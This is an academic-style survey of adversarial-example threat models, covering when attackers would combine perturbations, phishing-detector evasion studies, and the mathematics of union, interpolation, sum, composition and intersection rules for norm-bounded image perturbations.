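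### The argument for a plausible attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that security research should start from a plausible attacker. They say anyone who proposes rules for the attacker should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. Most of the defence papers they surveyed assumed an attacker who is given a randomly drawn image and can change it only within a small norm budget. They knew of no applied work that used these rules to secure a real system and also analysed the threats to it.

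They classify attackers by what the altered input has to preserve. The last column of the table extends their classification to mixtures.

| Constraint on the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | Consequence for mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the input from the original | They found no convincing one | Only faint changes can combine |
| The content must survive | An illegal stream of a boxing match | Any edits that viewers tolerate can combine |
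| The input must not look suspicious | A disguise that has to get past guards | The changes must look natural together |
| The input must deliver something | Spam or malware | The attacker can build the input from scratch, so there may be no original to perturb |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone | Nothing limits the number or size of changes |

Viewers of an illegal boxing stream want the attacker to succeed, and they will put up with cropping, a large border or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow the match. The attacker therefore has no reason to keep the changes invisible, and in practice makes large, obvious ones. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny or may work for longer before someone detects it. But an attacker who prefers subtlety can still make a larger change if a subtle one fails.

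Many papers motivate small perturbations with an attacker who puts carefully designed stickers on a stop sign to fool self-driving cars. In their best-known example, Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle. An attacker will compare an adversarial perturbation with every other way of reaching the same goal, including ways that don't involve the model.

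An attacker who can make visible changes has little reason to combine two invisible ones. A threat model that combines ℓ1 noise and ℓ∞ noise, both too faint to notice, therefore needs a special justification, such as a human inspector who compares the input with the original. This objection does not apply to a visible crop combined with a visible change of colour, but that mixture still needs a reason for the second edit, because the attacker could instead crop more heavily or start from a different picture. One possible reason is that a single edit may ruin the picture if it is made too strong. Heavy blurring eventually makes a picture useless, while moderate blurring with a slight rotation may evade a filter and leave the picture recognisable.

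The argument dates from 2018, and the attack on Magika is a partial exception to it. Nasr and colleagues agree that adversarial perturbations are rarely an attacker's easiest option, but they present Gmail's pipeline as a case where an attacker should use one. Changing a few bytes sent the file to the wrong scanner, so the attacker could avoid the laborious work of hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised one. Even here, the attacker had reason to make one well-chosen kind of change rather than several harder ones.

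### How edits affect the intended audience

A phisher gains nothing by evading a filter if victims then recognise the fake page. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, with 235 participants each, of how edits made to evade detection affect victims. Each participant judged screenshots of seven legitimate pages and eight phishing pages, covering 15 well-known brands. In the first study, all eight phishing pages were ordinary ones. In the second, the researchers had edited four to evade a detector they had built, and took the other four from the collection of real evasive pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had published.

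| Phishing pages | Share of judgements that recognised them as phishing |
|---|---|
| Without edits | 51% |
| Edited by the researchers: typos | 85% |
| Edited by the researchers: small images at the bottom, a visible password or a new background | 50–56%, depending on the edit |
| Real evasive pages | 63% |

The results for typos and for the real evasive pages differed significantly from the result for unedited pages, but the results for the other three edits did not. Participants in both studies recognised legitimate pages about equally well (86% and 88%), which suggests the two groups were similarly skilled.

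Heavier editing puts people off only in some cases, because the effect depends less on an edit's visual size than on what it affects. A new background changes much of the page, yet only 3 of the 89 comments that the researchers analysed on such pages mentioned it. Typos change only a few letters, but they cut the share of people deceived from 49% to 15%. If a phishing page's value is proportional to that share, the typos removed about 70% of the value, while the background removed almost none.

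Each page the researchers made had only one type of edit, so the study did not test mixtures. Two edits that people overlook separately might look odd together. The real phishing pages may contain several edits, but nobody counted them, and those pages imitated only eight of the brands. Participants detected the real pages more often, but this could be due to the number of edits, the kind of edits or careless work by the phishers. The researchers also told participants in advance that the study was about phishing, so ordinary users would probably recognise fewer pages of every kind.

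### When one cheap change is enough

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, calculated how much an attacker has to change to evade a detector. They used a public dataset of 11,055 websites, each with 30 features rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The simulated attacker can only move features towards legitimate, and each move has a cost.

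- Surface features, such as the links on the page or its security certificate, cost 1 per step, so moving one from suspicious to legitimate costs 2.
- Features such as the length of the domain's registration cost 3 per step.
- Features such as the domain's age or the site's traffic cost 4 per step.

The units measure effort, not money. A phisher can make a one-unit change within a day, while a four-unit change takes weeks. Time matters because the median phishing campaign lasts less than 21 hours, according to earlier measurements that the researchers cite.

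The researchers trained four standard classifiers, took 300 phishing sites that all four detected, and searched for the lowest-cost set of changes that would let each site evade detection. The median cost was 2 for every classifier, and 31% of sites needed only one step at a cost of 1. Almost all sites could evade detection with a budget of 4. Depending on the classifier, 82% to 96% of the changes affected the same three surface features.

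Nearly a third of the sites therefore needed only one small change, which supports the case against mixing. The median is less informative, because a cost of 2 can mean either a single edit that moves one surface feature two steps or a mixture that moves two features one step each. For two of the classifiers, at least a quarter of the sites cost 3 or more, which probably means changes to at least two features, since the three low-cost features dominated. The simulated attacks thus involve some mixing, but only in small amounts.

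The estimates of how hard each feature is to change are assumptions, and the dataset is from 2015 and omits modern signals such as a page's visual similarity to the original. The simulated phisher could also check every attempt against the detector, but this assumption matters less than one might expect, because a simpler search with only 50 to 500 queries did nearly as well. The exact numbers are unlikely to hold for a current detector, but the gap between features that are easy to change and those that are hard to change probably will.

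### When filters adapt

The main argument for mixing is that a single edit stops working once the filter's operators learn about it. Gilmer and colleagues describe spam and malware detection as repeated games, in which each side responds to the other. If an attacker follows a fixed procedure, the defender can collect the resulting examples and train a new model on them. The attacker then has to change the procedure, and adding a second edit to a familiar one is an easy change.

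But attackers can also replace the first edit instead of adding to it. Allagan and colleagues tested this by assigning a higher cost to the security certificate feature. With all 30 features available, the median cost stayed at 2 because the simulated phisher switched to other low-cost features. A union threat model already covers this kind of substitution if it lists the alternatives.

They also tested detectors that used only eight features, mostly high-cost ones, and did not let the simulated phisher make the highest-cost features fully legitimate. For three of the four classifiers, 17–19% of sites then could not evade detection within a budget of 18. For the rest, the median cost remained 2. If longer combinations had often restored success, many of the blocked sites would have become evadable at a higher cost. Instead, most sites could be disguised either at low cost or not at all within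 the budget. However, the simulated phisher could only remove suspicious signs, and an attacker who can also add reassuring content might find combinations that work.

Filter adaptation is a good reason to expect attackers to change their methods, but it favours mixing edits only where the alternatives to the first edit are also weak. For example, an advertiser has more reason to combine blurring, rotation and covered areas if the platform already recognises each of them separately than if switching from blurring to rotation would work.

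### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. An advertiser gains 10 from each picture that passes a filter. With one edit, a picture passes 40% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.40 × 10 = 4.0. With two edits, it passes 55% of the time, but the picture is less attractive and brings in only 8, and the second edit costs an extra 0.2. The expected gain is then 0.55 × 8 − 0.2 = 4.2, so the advertiser does slightly better by mixing.

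The table shows how far each number has to move, with the others fixed, before one edit becomes the better choice.

| Number | In the example | One edit is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with two edits | 55% | below 52.5% |
| Value of a passed picture with two edits | 8 | below about 7.64 |
| Extra cost of the second edit | 0.2 | above 0.4 |
| Pass rate with one edit | 40% | above 42% |

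All of these changes are small. The real evasive pages in the user study deceived 37% of participants, about a quarter fewer than the 49% deceived by the unedited pages. A drop of that size would reduce the value from 10 to about 7.6 and make one edit the better choice. The comparison is loose, since the real pages may have had any number of edits, but it shows that an author with only rough estimates cannot determine motive by calculation when the options are this close.

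Larger changes in circumstances make the choice clearer. If the filter's operators train it on the first edit and that edit's pass rate falls to 20%, the expected gain from using it alone falls to 2.0. Two edits are then better if they pass more than 27.5% of the time. Penalties for failure also favour mixing. If each rejected picture reduces the advertiser's gain by 1, perhaps because the platform suspends an account, one edit yields 4.0 − 0.6 = 3.4 and two yield 4.2 − 0.45 = 3.75.

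Free retries change the advertiser's best plan. Suppose the filter always gives the same answer for the same picture, and every picture that passes with one edit would also pass with two. The advertiser can then upload each picture with one edit and add the second only if the filter rejects it. With one edit, 40% of pictures pass at the full value of 10. The other 60% get a second edit at an extra cost of 0.2 each, and 15% of all pictures then pass at a value of 8. The expected gain is 4.0 + 1.2 − 0.12 = 5.08 per picture, which is better than always using one edit or always using two. Most of this advertiser's successful pictures would carry a single edit, so a moderator sampling them might conclude that mixing was a minor concern. But if the filter were changed to stop all pictures with one edit and no additional pictures with two, 55% could still get through.

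## Choosing the rule by which perturbations combine

A threat model that lists several perturbation types and a budget for each also needs a combination rule to determine which inputs an attacker can reach. Suppose an advertiser may blur a picture by up to 5 pixels and rotate it by up to 20°. The combination rule specifies whether one picture may have both edits and, if so, whether both may use their full budgets. Five rules cover the common cases: union, interpolation, full-budget sum, sequential composition and intersection.

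### An example with 3,072 pixel values

Maini and colleagues set three budgets for noise on CIFAR-10 images: 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Each image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Two perturbations make good test cases because each uses up exactly one of these budgets. The spread change adds 0.03 to all 3,072 values, and the sparse change adds 1 to each of just 12 values. Those 12 values are assumed to start at 0, and the others at no more than 0.97, so that both changes keep every value between 0 and 1.

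An attacker could combine the two perturbations by taking their midpoint, which adds half of each, or their sum, which adds all of both. The sum would take the 12 values to 1.03, above the valid range, so they are capped at 1.

| Change | ℓ∞ norm (budget 0.03) | ℓ2 norm (budget 0.5) | ℓ1 norm (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: 0.03 on all 3,072 values | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92.16 |
| Sparse: 1 on 12 values | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
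| Midpoint: 0.515 on 12 values, 0.015 on the rest | 0.515 | 1.97 | 52.08 |
| Sum: 1 on 12 values, 0.03 on the rest | 1 | 3.84 | 103.8 |

The spread change has an ℓ1 norm nearly eight times the ℓ1 budget, and the sparse change has an ℓ∞ norm 33 times the ℓ∞ budget, so neither lies in the other's ball. Both also lie outside the ℓ2 ball.

### Union

Let S and T be the sets of perturbations that two types permit. Their union, S ∪ T, contains every perturbation in at least one of them and describes the choosing attacker. The union of the three balls contains the spread and sparse changes but not the midpoint or the sum, because each of those exceeds all three budgets.

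Norm balls (apart from ℓ0) are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Their union is usually not convex, because the midpoint of two permitted changes may not be permitted, as in the example. The exception is when one ball contains all the others, because the union is then just that ball. For an ℓ1 ball of radius ε1 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞ in d dimensions, neither contains the other if ε1 lies between ε∞ and d·ε∞. In the example, these limits are 0.03 and 92.16, and the ℓ1 radius of 12 lies well between them.

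In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) tested normally trained models and found evidence that a second perturbation type gives the choosing attacker new ways to succeed. Attacks of two types could find the same perturbations even when neither ball contains the other. At the radii in their experiments, however, none of the adversarial examples from ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks fell inside the other norm's ball.

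### Interpolation

Under interpolation, the attacker splits one budget between the types. A perturbation is permitted if it belongs to

b·S + (1 − b)·T for some b from 0 to 1,

where b·S means every perturbation in S scaled down by the factor b, and the plus sign means adding one perturbation from each set. Tramèr and Boneh introduced this rule for adversarial examples. If S is the ℓ1 ball and T the ℓ∞ ball, b = 0.5 gives the attacker an ℓ1 budget of 6 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015. The midpoint uses exactly these amounts, so it is permitted. So are the spread change (b = 0) and the sparse change (b = 1). With three types, the three shares add up to 1.

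The rule describes an attacker limited by a single overall tolerance, such as that of a viewer who will accept a certain amount of damage to a picture regardless of its kind. It assumes that the perturbation types trade off in proportion, so an attacker who uses half the permitted noise has exactly half of the other budget left. Real viewers may not weigh different kinds of damage in this way.

#### Why interpolation gives the convex hull

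The convex hull of a set consists of all weighted averages of its points, and is the smallest convex set that contains them. If S and T are convex, interpolation gives exactly the convex hull of S ∪ T.

1. Every interpolated perturbation is in the hull. It has the form b·s + (1 − b)·t, with s in S and t in T, so it is a weighted average of two points in the union.
2. Every point in the hull is an interpolated perturbation. Such a point is a weighted average of finitely many points, each from S or T. Let b be the total weight of the points from S. Because S is convex, the weighted average of those points, with their weights divided by b, is a single point s in S. In the same way, the remaining points average to a single point t in T. The original point is therefore b·s + (1 − b)·t. If b is 0 or 1, the point is simply in T or S.

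Adding up the 3,072 entries of a perturbation shows that the sum of the two example changes breaks the interpolation rule. The total is at most 12 for any perturbation in the ℓ1 ball and at most 92.16 for any in the ℓ∞ ball, so it is at most 92.16 for any weighted average of the two. For the sum of the two example changes, the total is 103.8.

The second half of the proof fails for sets that are not convex. Rotations are one example, because averaging a picture rotated 10° to the left with the same picture rotated 10° to the right gives a double exposure, which no rotation produces. ℓ0 balls are another, because averaging two perturbations that each change 10 pixels can give a perturbation that changes 20.

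For such types, "scaling down" is also ambiguous. Halving every entry of an ℓ0 perturbation makes the changes fainter but changes the same number of pixels, whereas halving the budget allows half as many pixels to change. Tramèr and Boneh scale the budget for rotations, so b = 0.5 reduces a limit of 30° to 15°. A threat model that interpolates types other than norm balls should specify whether it scales the perturbation or the budget.

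### Which other norm balls fit inside the hull

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms belong to a family. For any p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Croce and Hein calculated the largest ℓp ball that fits inside the hull of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball when neither contains the other. Its radius is

ε1 / (ε1/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞, and q is the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the example, ε1/ε∞ is 12/0.03 = 400, so α = 0. For p = 2, q is also 2 and the radius is 12/√400 = 0.6.

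They also calculated the largest ℓp ball inside the union alone, which has radius

(ε∞^p + (ε1 − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

For the example's budgets, the two formulas give the following radii.

| Norm | Largest ball in the union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls | Largest ball in their hull |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1.5 | 0.83 | 1.63 |
| ℓ2 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| ℓ3 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

A perturbation of 0.03 on one value and about 0.0039 on each of the other 3,071 reaches both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits, so any enlargement takes it out of both balls. Its ℓ2 norm is only 0.218, and it is still well inside the convex hull. An attacker can leave the hull by changing 400 values by slightly more than 0.03 each. Those changes add up to more than 12, the maximum total for 400 values in either ball and therefore in any weighted average of points from the two. The ℓ2 norm of this perturbation is just over 0.03 × √400 = 0.6.

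No point on the hull's boundary is closer to the origin than 0.6. Each flat face of the hull corresponds to a limit on a weighted sum of the entries, with weights w. The largest value of this sum is 12·‖w‖∞ in the ℓ1 ball and 0.03·‖w‖1 in the ℓ∞ ball, and the face's distance from the origin is the larger of the two divided by ‖w‖2. The larger of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, and in this case that root is 0.6·√(‖w‖∞·‖w‖1). Since ‖w‖2² never exceeds ‖w‖∞·‖w‖1, the distance is at least 0.6.

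The choice of rule therefore determines whether the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 matters. Under the union rule, it allows perturbations that exceed the other two budgets, such as a change of 0.1 to one value and 0.008 to all the others, which has an ℓ2 norm of 0.45. Under interpolation, the ℓ2 ball adds nothing because it already lies inside the convex hull of the other two balls.

#### What the hull means for a classifier

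The hull matters because a linear classifier that withstands every perturbation in the union also withstands every perturbation in the hull. Such a classifier compares a weighted sum of the pixel values with a threshold. Suppose an image scores 10 points above the threshold, the sparse change lowers its score by 6, and the spread change lowers it by 7. The midpoint of the two changes lowers it by 6.5, and no weighted average of them can lower it by more than the larger of the two does. Tramèr and Boneh prove the corresponding result for interpolated attacks and extend it to models that behave linearly within the two balls around each image.

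Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and apply a different linear formula in each. Croce and Hein used this property to train networks with proven robustness to every ℓp norm at once. The proof needs large enough linear regions around each image, and in a later paper they acknowledge that the method works only for small networks and fairly small radii.

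In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested whether the hull is a useful guide for ordinary networks. They trained versions of one CIFAR-10 network on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise with different pairs of radii. Every pair gave about the same ℓ2 radius in the hull, 0.62, but the ℓ2 radius in the union ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. The versions had similar robustness to ℓ2 noise, though it should have differed if only the union mattered.

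This supports the hull as a rule of thumb for ℓ2 noise, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the hull. The experiment used a single network design and did not attack it with mixtures such as the midpoint, whose ℓ2 norm of 1.97 puts it far outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.62.

### Full-budget sum

Under the full-budget sum, S + T, the attacker adds one perturbation from each set, and each perturbation can use its whole budget. This rule permits all four example changes, since the attacker can also set either perturbation to zero or use less than its full budget.

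For an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball, a perturbation is permitted if the amounts by which its entries exceed 0.03 in size add up to at most 12. Entries of 0.03 or less add nothing to the total, because the ℓ∞ part can account for the first 0.03 of every change and the ℓ1 part only has to cover the rest. For the midpoint, the total is 12 × (0.515 − 0.03) = 5.82, which is less than half of the ℓ1 budget.

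This rule suits an attacker whose limits come from separate sources. For example, someone who prints a picture and then photographs it may face one limit on print noise and another on camera noise, and the quality of the printer does not affect the camera. The rule is harder to justify if both budgets represent what the same viewer will tolerate, because that viewer may accept either change alone but reject the two together.

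For convex sets that include the zero perturbation, the full-budget sum contains everything that interpolation permits. The sum also fits inside the interpolated set scaled by two, since s + t is twice the midpoint of s and t. A method for interpolated attacks can therefore cover the full-budget sum if both radii are doubled, here to 24 and 0.06, although this also permits changes that the sum does not. The linear classifier above shows the difference between the rules. Without clipping, the sum of the two changes would lower the score by 6 + 7 = 13, which is enough to change the answer.

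### Sequential composition

Adding perturbations works for noise but not for an operation such as rotation, whose effect on each pixel depends on the image. Sequential composition applies one operation to the result of another, so an attacker with sets of operations F and G can turn an image x into g(f(x)) for any f in F and any g in G. This rule models how someone uses an image editor, and it suits the advertisements on Chinese social media that combined noise, rotation and covered areas.

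If both operations add noise and nothing needs clipping, the order makes no difference and the result is the full-budget sum. Clipping can make the order matter. For example, suppose a pixel has the value 0.99, one perturbation adds 0.03 and another subtracts 0.5. If the attacker adds first, the value is clipped to 1 and then falls to 0.5. If the attacker subtracts first, it falls to 0.49 and then rises to 0.52.

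With other operations, the order can matter more. Suppose the attacker adds noise of ±0.03 that averages zero, then stretches the contrast by a factor of 1.5. The noise in the final image is ±0.045, which exceeds the noise budget even though each step stayed within its own limit. If the attacker stretches the contrast first, the noise stays at ±0.03.

Rotation has the opposite effect. Software usually computes each pixel of a rotated picture as an average of neighbouring pixels, so noise of at most 0.03 is still at most 0.03 after the rotation. Rotation also leaves empty corners, which only noise added afterwards can change. Adding noise after the rotation therefore lets the attacker produce every picture that adding it before would, and some others.

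The rule should specify which orders are allowed, whether the attacker may use a type more than once, and at which step each budget applies. Without a limit on repeats, a 30° budget doesn't limit the total rotation to 30°, because the attacker can rotate the picture twice. The threat model also has to specify whether each step keeps its full budget. Tramèr and Boneh first rotated and shifted the picture, using a share b of the budget to allow up to 30b° and 3b pixels, and then added ℓ∞ noise with the remaining share 1 − b of the noise budget. This is sequential composition with a split budget, and the order of the steps and the budget split are separate choices.

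### Intersection

An intersection, S ∩ T, contains only the perturbations that satisfy every limit. It describes an attacker whose altered input has to pass several checks. Adding a limit to an intersection reduces the attacker's options, whereas adding a perturbation type under the other rules increases them.

None of the four example changes satisfies all three noise budgets. Changing 400 values by 0.03 each meets the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 limits exactly, but the ℓ2 norm of this change is 0.6, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. The attacker can change at most 277 values by 0.03 each without exceeding the ℓ2 limit.

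#### The valid range of pixel values

Almost every threat model for images already includes one intersection, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that attacks can go wrong when they apply this limit only after the norm limit. Earlier ℓ1 attacks moved a perturbation to the nearest point in the ℓ1 ball and then clipped pixel values to the valid range. The result satisfies both limits but may leave much of the ℓ1 budget unused.

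Suppose an image has two pixel values, 0.9 and 0.5, the ℓ1 budget is 0.6, and a gradient step would raise the values by 0.8 and 0.4. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball reduces these increases to 0.5 and 0.1. The first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping leaves a perturbation of (0.1, 0.1), which uses 0.2 of the budget. The nearest perturbation to the original step that satisfies both the budget and the pixel range is (0.1, 0.4), which uses 0.5. Croce and Hein found that projecting onto the intersection of the ℓ1 ball and the pixel range improved nearly all the attacks they compared, and that earlier work had overestimated robustness to ℓ1 noise.

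The sparse change in the example is also unusually concentrated, because most pixel values lie strictly between 0 and 1 and cannot move by a full unit without leaving the valid range. Croce and Hein calculate that, for an image with random values, the change that best follows the gradient affects more than 2ε1 values on average, or more than 24 at a budget of 12.

#### Sparse changes with a limit per pixel

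The few pixels that an ℓ0 attack changes usually stand out, so *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) also limits the size of each change. The altered image may differ from the original in at most k pixels, no colour value may change by more than ε, and all values must stay between 0 and 1. The allowed images form the intersection of an ℓ0 ball, an ℓ∞ ball and the valid range. A pixel counts once towards k even if all three of its colour values change.

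PGD with these limits requires finding the nearest permitted image after each step. Croce and Hein do this in two stages. They first clip every value to its permitted range, ignoring the limit on the number of pixels. They then calculate, for each pixel, how much closer the result is to the proposed image if that pixel's change is kept. They keep the changes to the k pixels with the largest gains and return all the others to their original values.

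With the same limit for every pixel, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, some altered pixels still stood out, especially against a plain background such as the sky. Croce and Hein therefore also tried a limit that depends on the picture. They measured how much each colour value varies between a pixel and its immediate neighbours, horizontally and vertically, and based the limit on the smaller variation. Pixels in areas of uniform colour or on perfectly horizontal or vertical edges cannot change at all, while pixels in busy areas can change more.

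The extra limit made attacks much less effective. When attacks could change 10 pixels to any colour, the best one reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 88.4% on clean images to 2.2%. Under the picture-dependent limit, the best attack could change 100 pixels but only reduced accuracy to 27.6%, though it still made the classifier misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly.

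#### Why elastic-net attacks are different

Some attacks involve two norms without setting a limit on either. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, borrow a penalty from statistics known as the elastic net, which adds an ℓ1 term to a squared ℓ2 term. For an original image x0 and a target class t, their attack looks for an image x between 0 and 1 that minimises

c·f(x, t) + β·‖x − x0‖1 + ‖x − x0‖2².

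The function f is high when the model is far from giving the target answer and reaches its minimum once the model gives that answer with a chosen margin. The constant c weights success against the size of the change, and β weights the ℓ1 term. With β = 0, the method becomes Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack.

This formula lets a decrease in one norm offset an increase in the other, whereas an intersection limits both. In the example, the penalty is 92.16β + 2.76 for the spread change and 12β + 12 for the sparse one. The spread change therefore has the smaller penalty when β is below about 0.115, and the sparse change does when β is above that. Neither change is forbidden, since a large enough gain in f can outweigh any penalty.

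Setting a maximum value for the penalty would turn it into a threat model. The resulting set would not be the intersection of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ2 ball, because the two terms would share one limit, so a larger value of one would leave less room for the other.

Researchers often use elastic-net attacks to test a single norm. Tramèr and Boneh, for instance, used one as an ℓ1 attack and discarded any result outside the ℓ1 ball. Such results are evidence only about ℓ1 noise, even though the search involved two norms.

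### Matching the rule to the attacker

The table matches descriptions of attackers to rules and shows which of the four example changes each rule permits.

| What the attacker can do | Rule | Example changes permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Use one type per input, with its whole budget | Union | Spread, sparse |
| Add several kinds of noise, but more of one leaves less for the others | Interpolation | Spread, sparse, midpoint |
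| Add several kinds of noise, each up to its own limit | Full-budget sum | All four |
| Apply operations one after another | Sequential composition | All four with full budgets; all but the sum if the steps share one budget |
| Make only changes that satisfy every limit at once | Intersection | None |

An author choosing between the rules should start from whatever limits the perturbations. A tool that applies only one edit to each picture suggests a union. If one viewer has to accept the finished picture, interpolation or a split-budget sequence is a reasonable first approximation. Separate physical limits suggest giving each perturbation its full budget, and several automatic checks on the same input suggest an intersection. These conditions can occur together, as when an attacker adds two kinds of noise, each with its full budget, and the combined noise must pass a check on its total size.

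A common error is to test a model against a union and then claim that it is robust to combinations. The model of Maini and colleagues has 47.0% accuracy against the union of the three balls in the example. That figure covers the spread and sparse changes but not their midpoint or their sum. Tramèr and Boneh measured the difference for a CIFAR-10 model trained on ℓ∞ noise and rotations. Its accuracy was 65.7% against the union and 56.0% when the attacker could interpolate.

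This error is easy to make because of the field's vocabulary. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, motivate their defence with real-world adversaries who "can use multiple" ℓp perturbations, which a reader could take to mean several in one image. Their formal definition is a union and they report union accuracy, so the paper makes no false claim. Maini and colleagues describe an attack that incorporates several perturbation models into one procedure. It compares steps for all the norms as it searches, but every perturbation it produces lies in one of the balls, so it is not a mixed attack.

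The convex hull result does not justify the wider claim either. It is exact for linear classifiers but only a rule of thumb for neural networks. Even for linear classifiers, it covers interpolated noise but not sums of perturbations that each use their full budget, and it does not apply to rotations. A paper that has tested only the union should say that its model withstands each listed type "when applied alone".

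## Testing whether a mixture beats the best single perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh proved in 2019 that, against a linear classifier, an attacker who interpolates between two types of norm-bounded noise defeats no more inputs than one who chooses a single type for each input, even though interpolation allows many more perturbations. They also proved that interpolation can help if one type is rotation or the classifier is not linear. In their experiments on neural networks, mixing noise with rotation gave the attacker a large gain, and mixing two norms gave a small one.

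### Two kinds of noise against a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, an input's margin is the distance between the weighted sum of its values and the classifier's threshold. To change the classification, an attacker has to push the sum across the threshold, which requires a shift larger than the margin.

Tramèr and Boneh prove (Claim 3) that a linear classifier has the same robust accuracy against attacks that interpolate between two norm balls as against the union of the two balls.

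1. Let M be the furthest that any perturbation in S can move the total towards the threshold, and let K be the same for T.
2. An interpolated perturbation has the form b·s + (1 − b)·t, with s in S and t in T. Because the classifier is linear, this moves the total by b times the effect of s plus (1 − b) times the effect of t, which is at most b·M + (1 − b)·K.
3. A weighted average of M and K cannot exceed the larger of the two. An input that withstands both balls therefore withstands every interpolated perturbation.
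4. Setting b to 1 or 0 gives the attacker all of S or all of T, so interpolation also does no worse than the union.

Croce and Hein give a geometric version of the argument. A linear classifier splits the input space in two with a flat boundary. If both balls around an input lie on the same side, so does every line segment between their points, and therefore their convex hull.

In one example, an attacker wants to lower the weighted sum of two input values. The weights are 3 and 1, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.1, and the ℓ1 radius is 0.2.

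| Attacker | Amounts subtracted from the two values | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise alone | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| ℓ1 noise alone | 0.2 and 0 | 0.6 |
| Interpolation, half of each budget | 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 |
| Interpolation, best split | 0.2 and 0 (all ℓ1) | 0.6 |
| Full-budget sum | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 |

An input with a margin of 0.8 withstands either kind of noise alone and every interpolated attack, but not both kinds added together at full budget. Against a linear classifier, adding both at full budget always moves the total by M + K, so Claim 3 does not guarantee robustness to this attack.

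The claim also does not account for the valid range of pixel values. Suppose a linear classifier gives five pixel values weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the first value can fall by only 0.1 before it reaches zero. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.05 and the ℓ1 radius is 0.2. ℓ∞ noise lowers the weighted sum by 0.35. ℓ1 noise lowers it by 0.4, because half of the budget has to go to values with a weight of 1. An interpolated attack can lower the first value by 0.067 with a third of the ℓ1 budget, then lower all five by 0.033 with two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget. The first value then falls by exactly 0.1, and the weighted sum falls by 0.433. Interpolation can therefore do slightly better than either perturbation alone, even against a linear classifier, if only the finished image has to stay within the valid range.

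### Why rotation is different

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 4 concerns ℓ∞ noise mixed with rotations and shifts. In its artificial data, each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 features. The feature x0 follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1/α², where α is a positive constant. The other d features have mean yα/√d and variance 1, so each reveals very little about the label. A rotation or shift moves x0 to another position by swapping it with one of these weak features. The budget N is the number of positions x0 can occupy. For instance, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

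The theorem assumes a linear classifier whose weights are all positive, with the largest on x0, and a budget N greater than 2. Under these conditions, the classifier's error rate is strictly higher against the interpolated attack than against the union.

A small example shows how the attacker gains by combining perturbations. Let the weights be 3, 1, 1 and 1, the input (0.3, 0, 0, 0) and the threshold 0.24. The weighted sum is 0.9, so the margin is 0.66. The attacker can add noise within a budget of 0.1 and move the 0.3 to any of the four positions.

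- Noise alone lowers the total by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, which is not enough.
- Moving the large value to a position with weight 1 lowers the total from 0.9 to 0.3, also by 0.6.
- With half of each budget, the attacker can still make that move, since it needs only two of the four positions. The remaining noise budget of 0.05 lowers the total by another 0.3. The combined fall is 0.9, and the attack succeeds.

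Halving a noise budget halves the damage that noise can do to a linear classifier, but halving a rotation budget may not reduce the damage at all, because the most damaging rotation may lie well inside the permitted range. If the worst angle for a photograph is 12° and the limit is 30°, the attacker needs only 40% of the rotation budget and can use the other 60% for noise. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fooled ImageNet classifiers were scattered over the range, with gaps between them.

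Theorem 4 guarantees some gain but doesn't establish how large it is, and swapping two features is a crude model of rotating a picture.

### A non-linear model that resists only the union

Claim 3 can fail for two norms if the model is not linear. Tramèr and Boneh prove this in an appendix, using similar artificial data except that x0 is exactly +1 or −1 and matches the label 97.7% of the time. When there are 400 weak features, each has a mean of 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.15 and the ℓ1 radius is 3.

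The non-linear classifier adds 3 times the sign of x0 to 0.1 times the sum of the weak features, and outputs +1 if the result is positive. For an input with label +1 and x0 = 1, the weak-feature term averages 4, so the score averages 7. ℓ∞ noise can lower the weak features enough to reduce the score by 6, but it cannot change the sign of x0, so the average falls to 1. ℓ1 noise can reverse the sign of x0, which also reduces the score by 6, but its remaining budget hardly affects a sum of 400 features.

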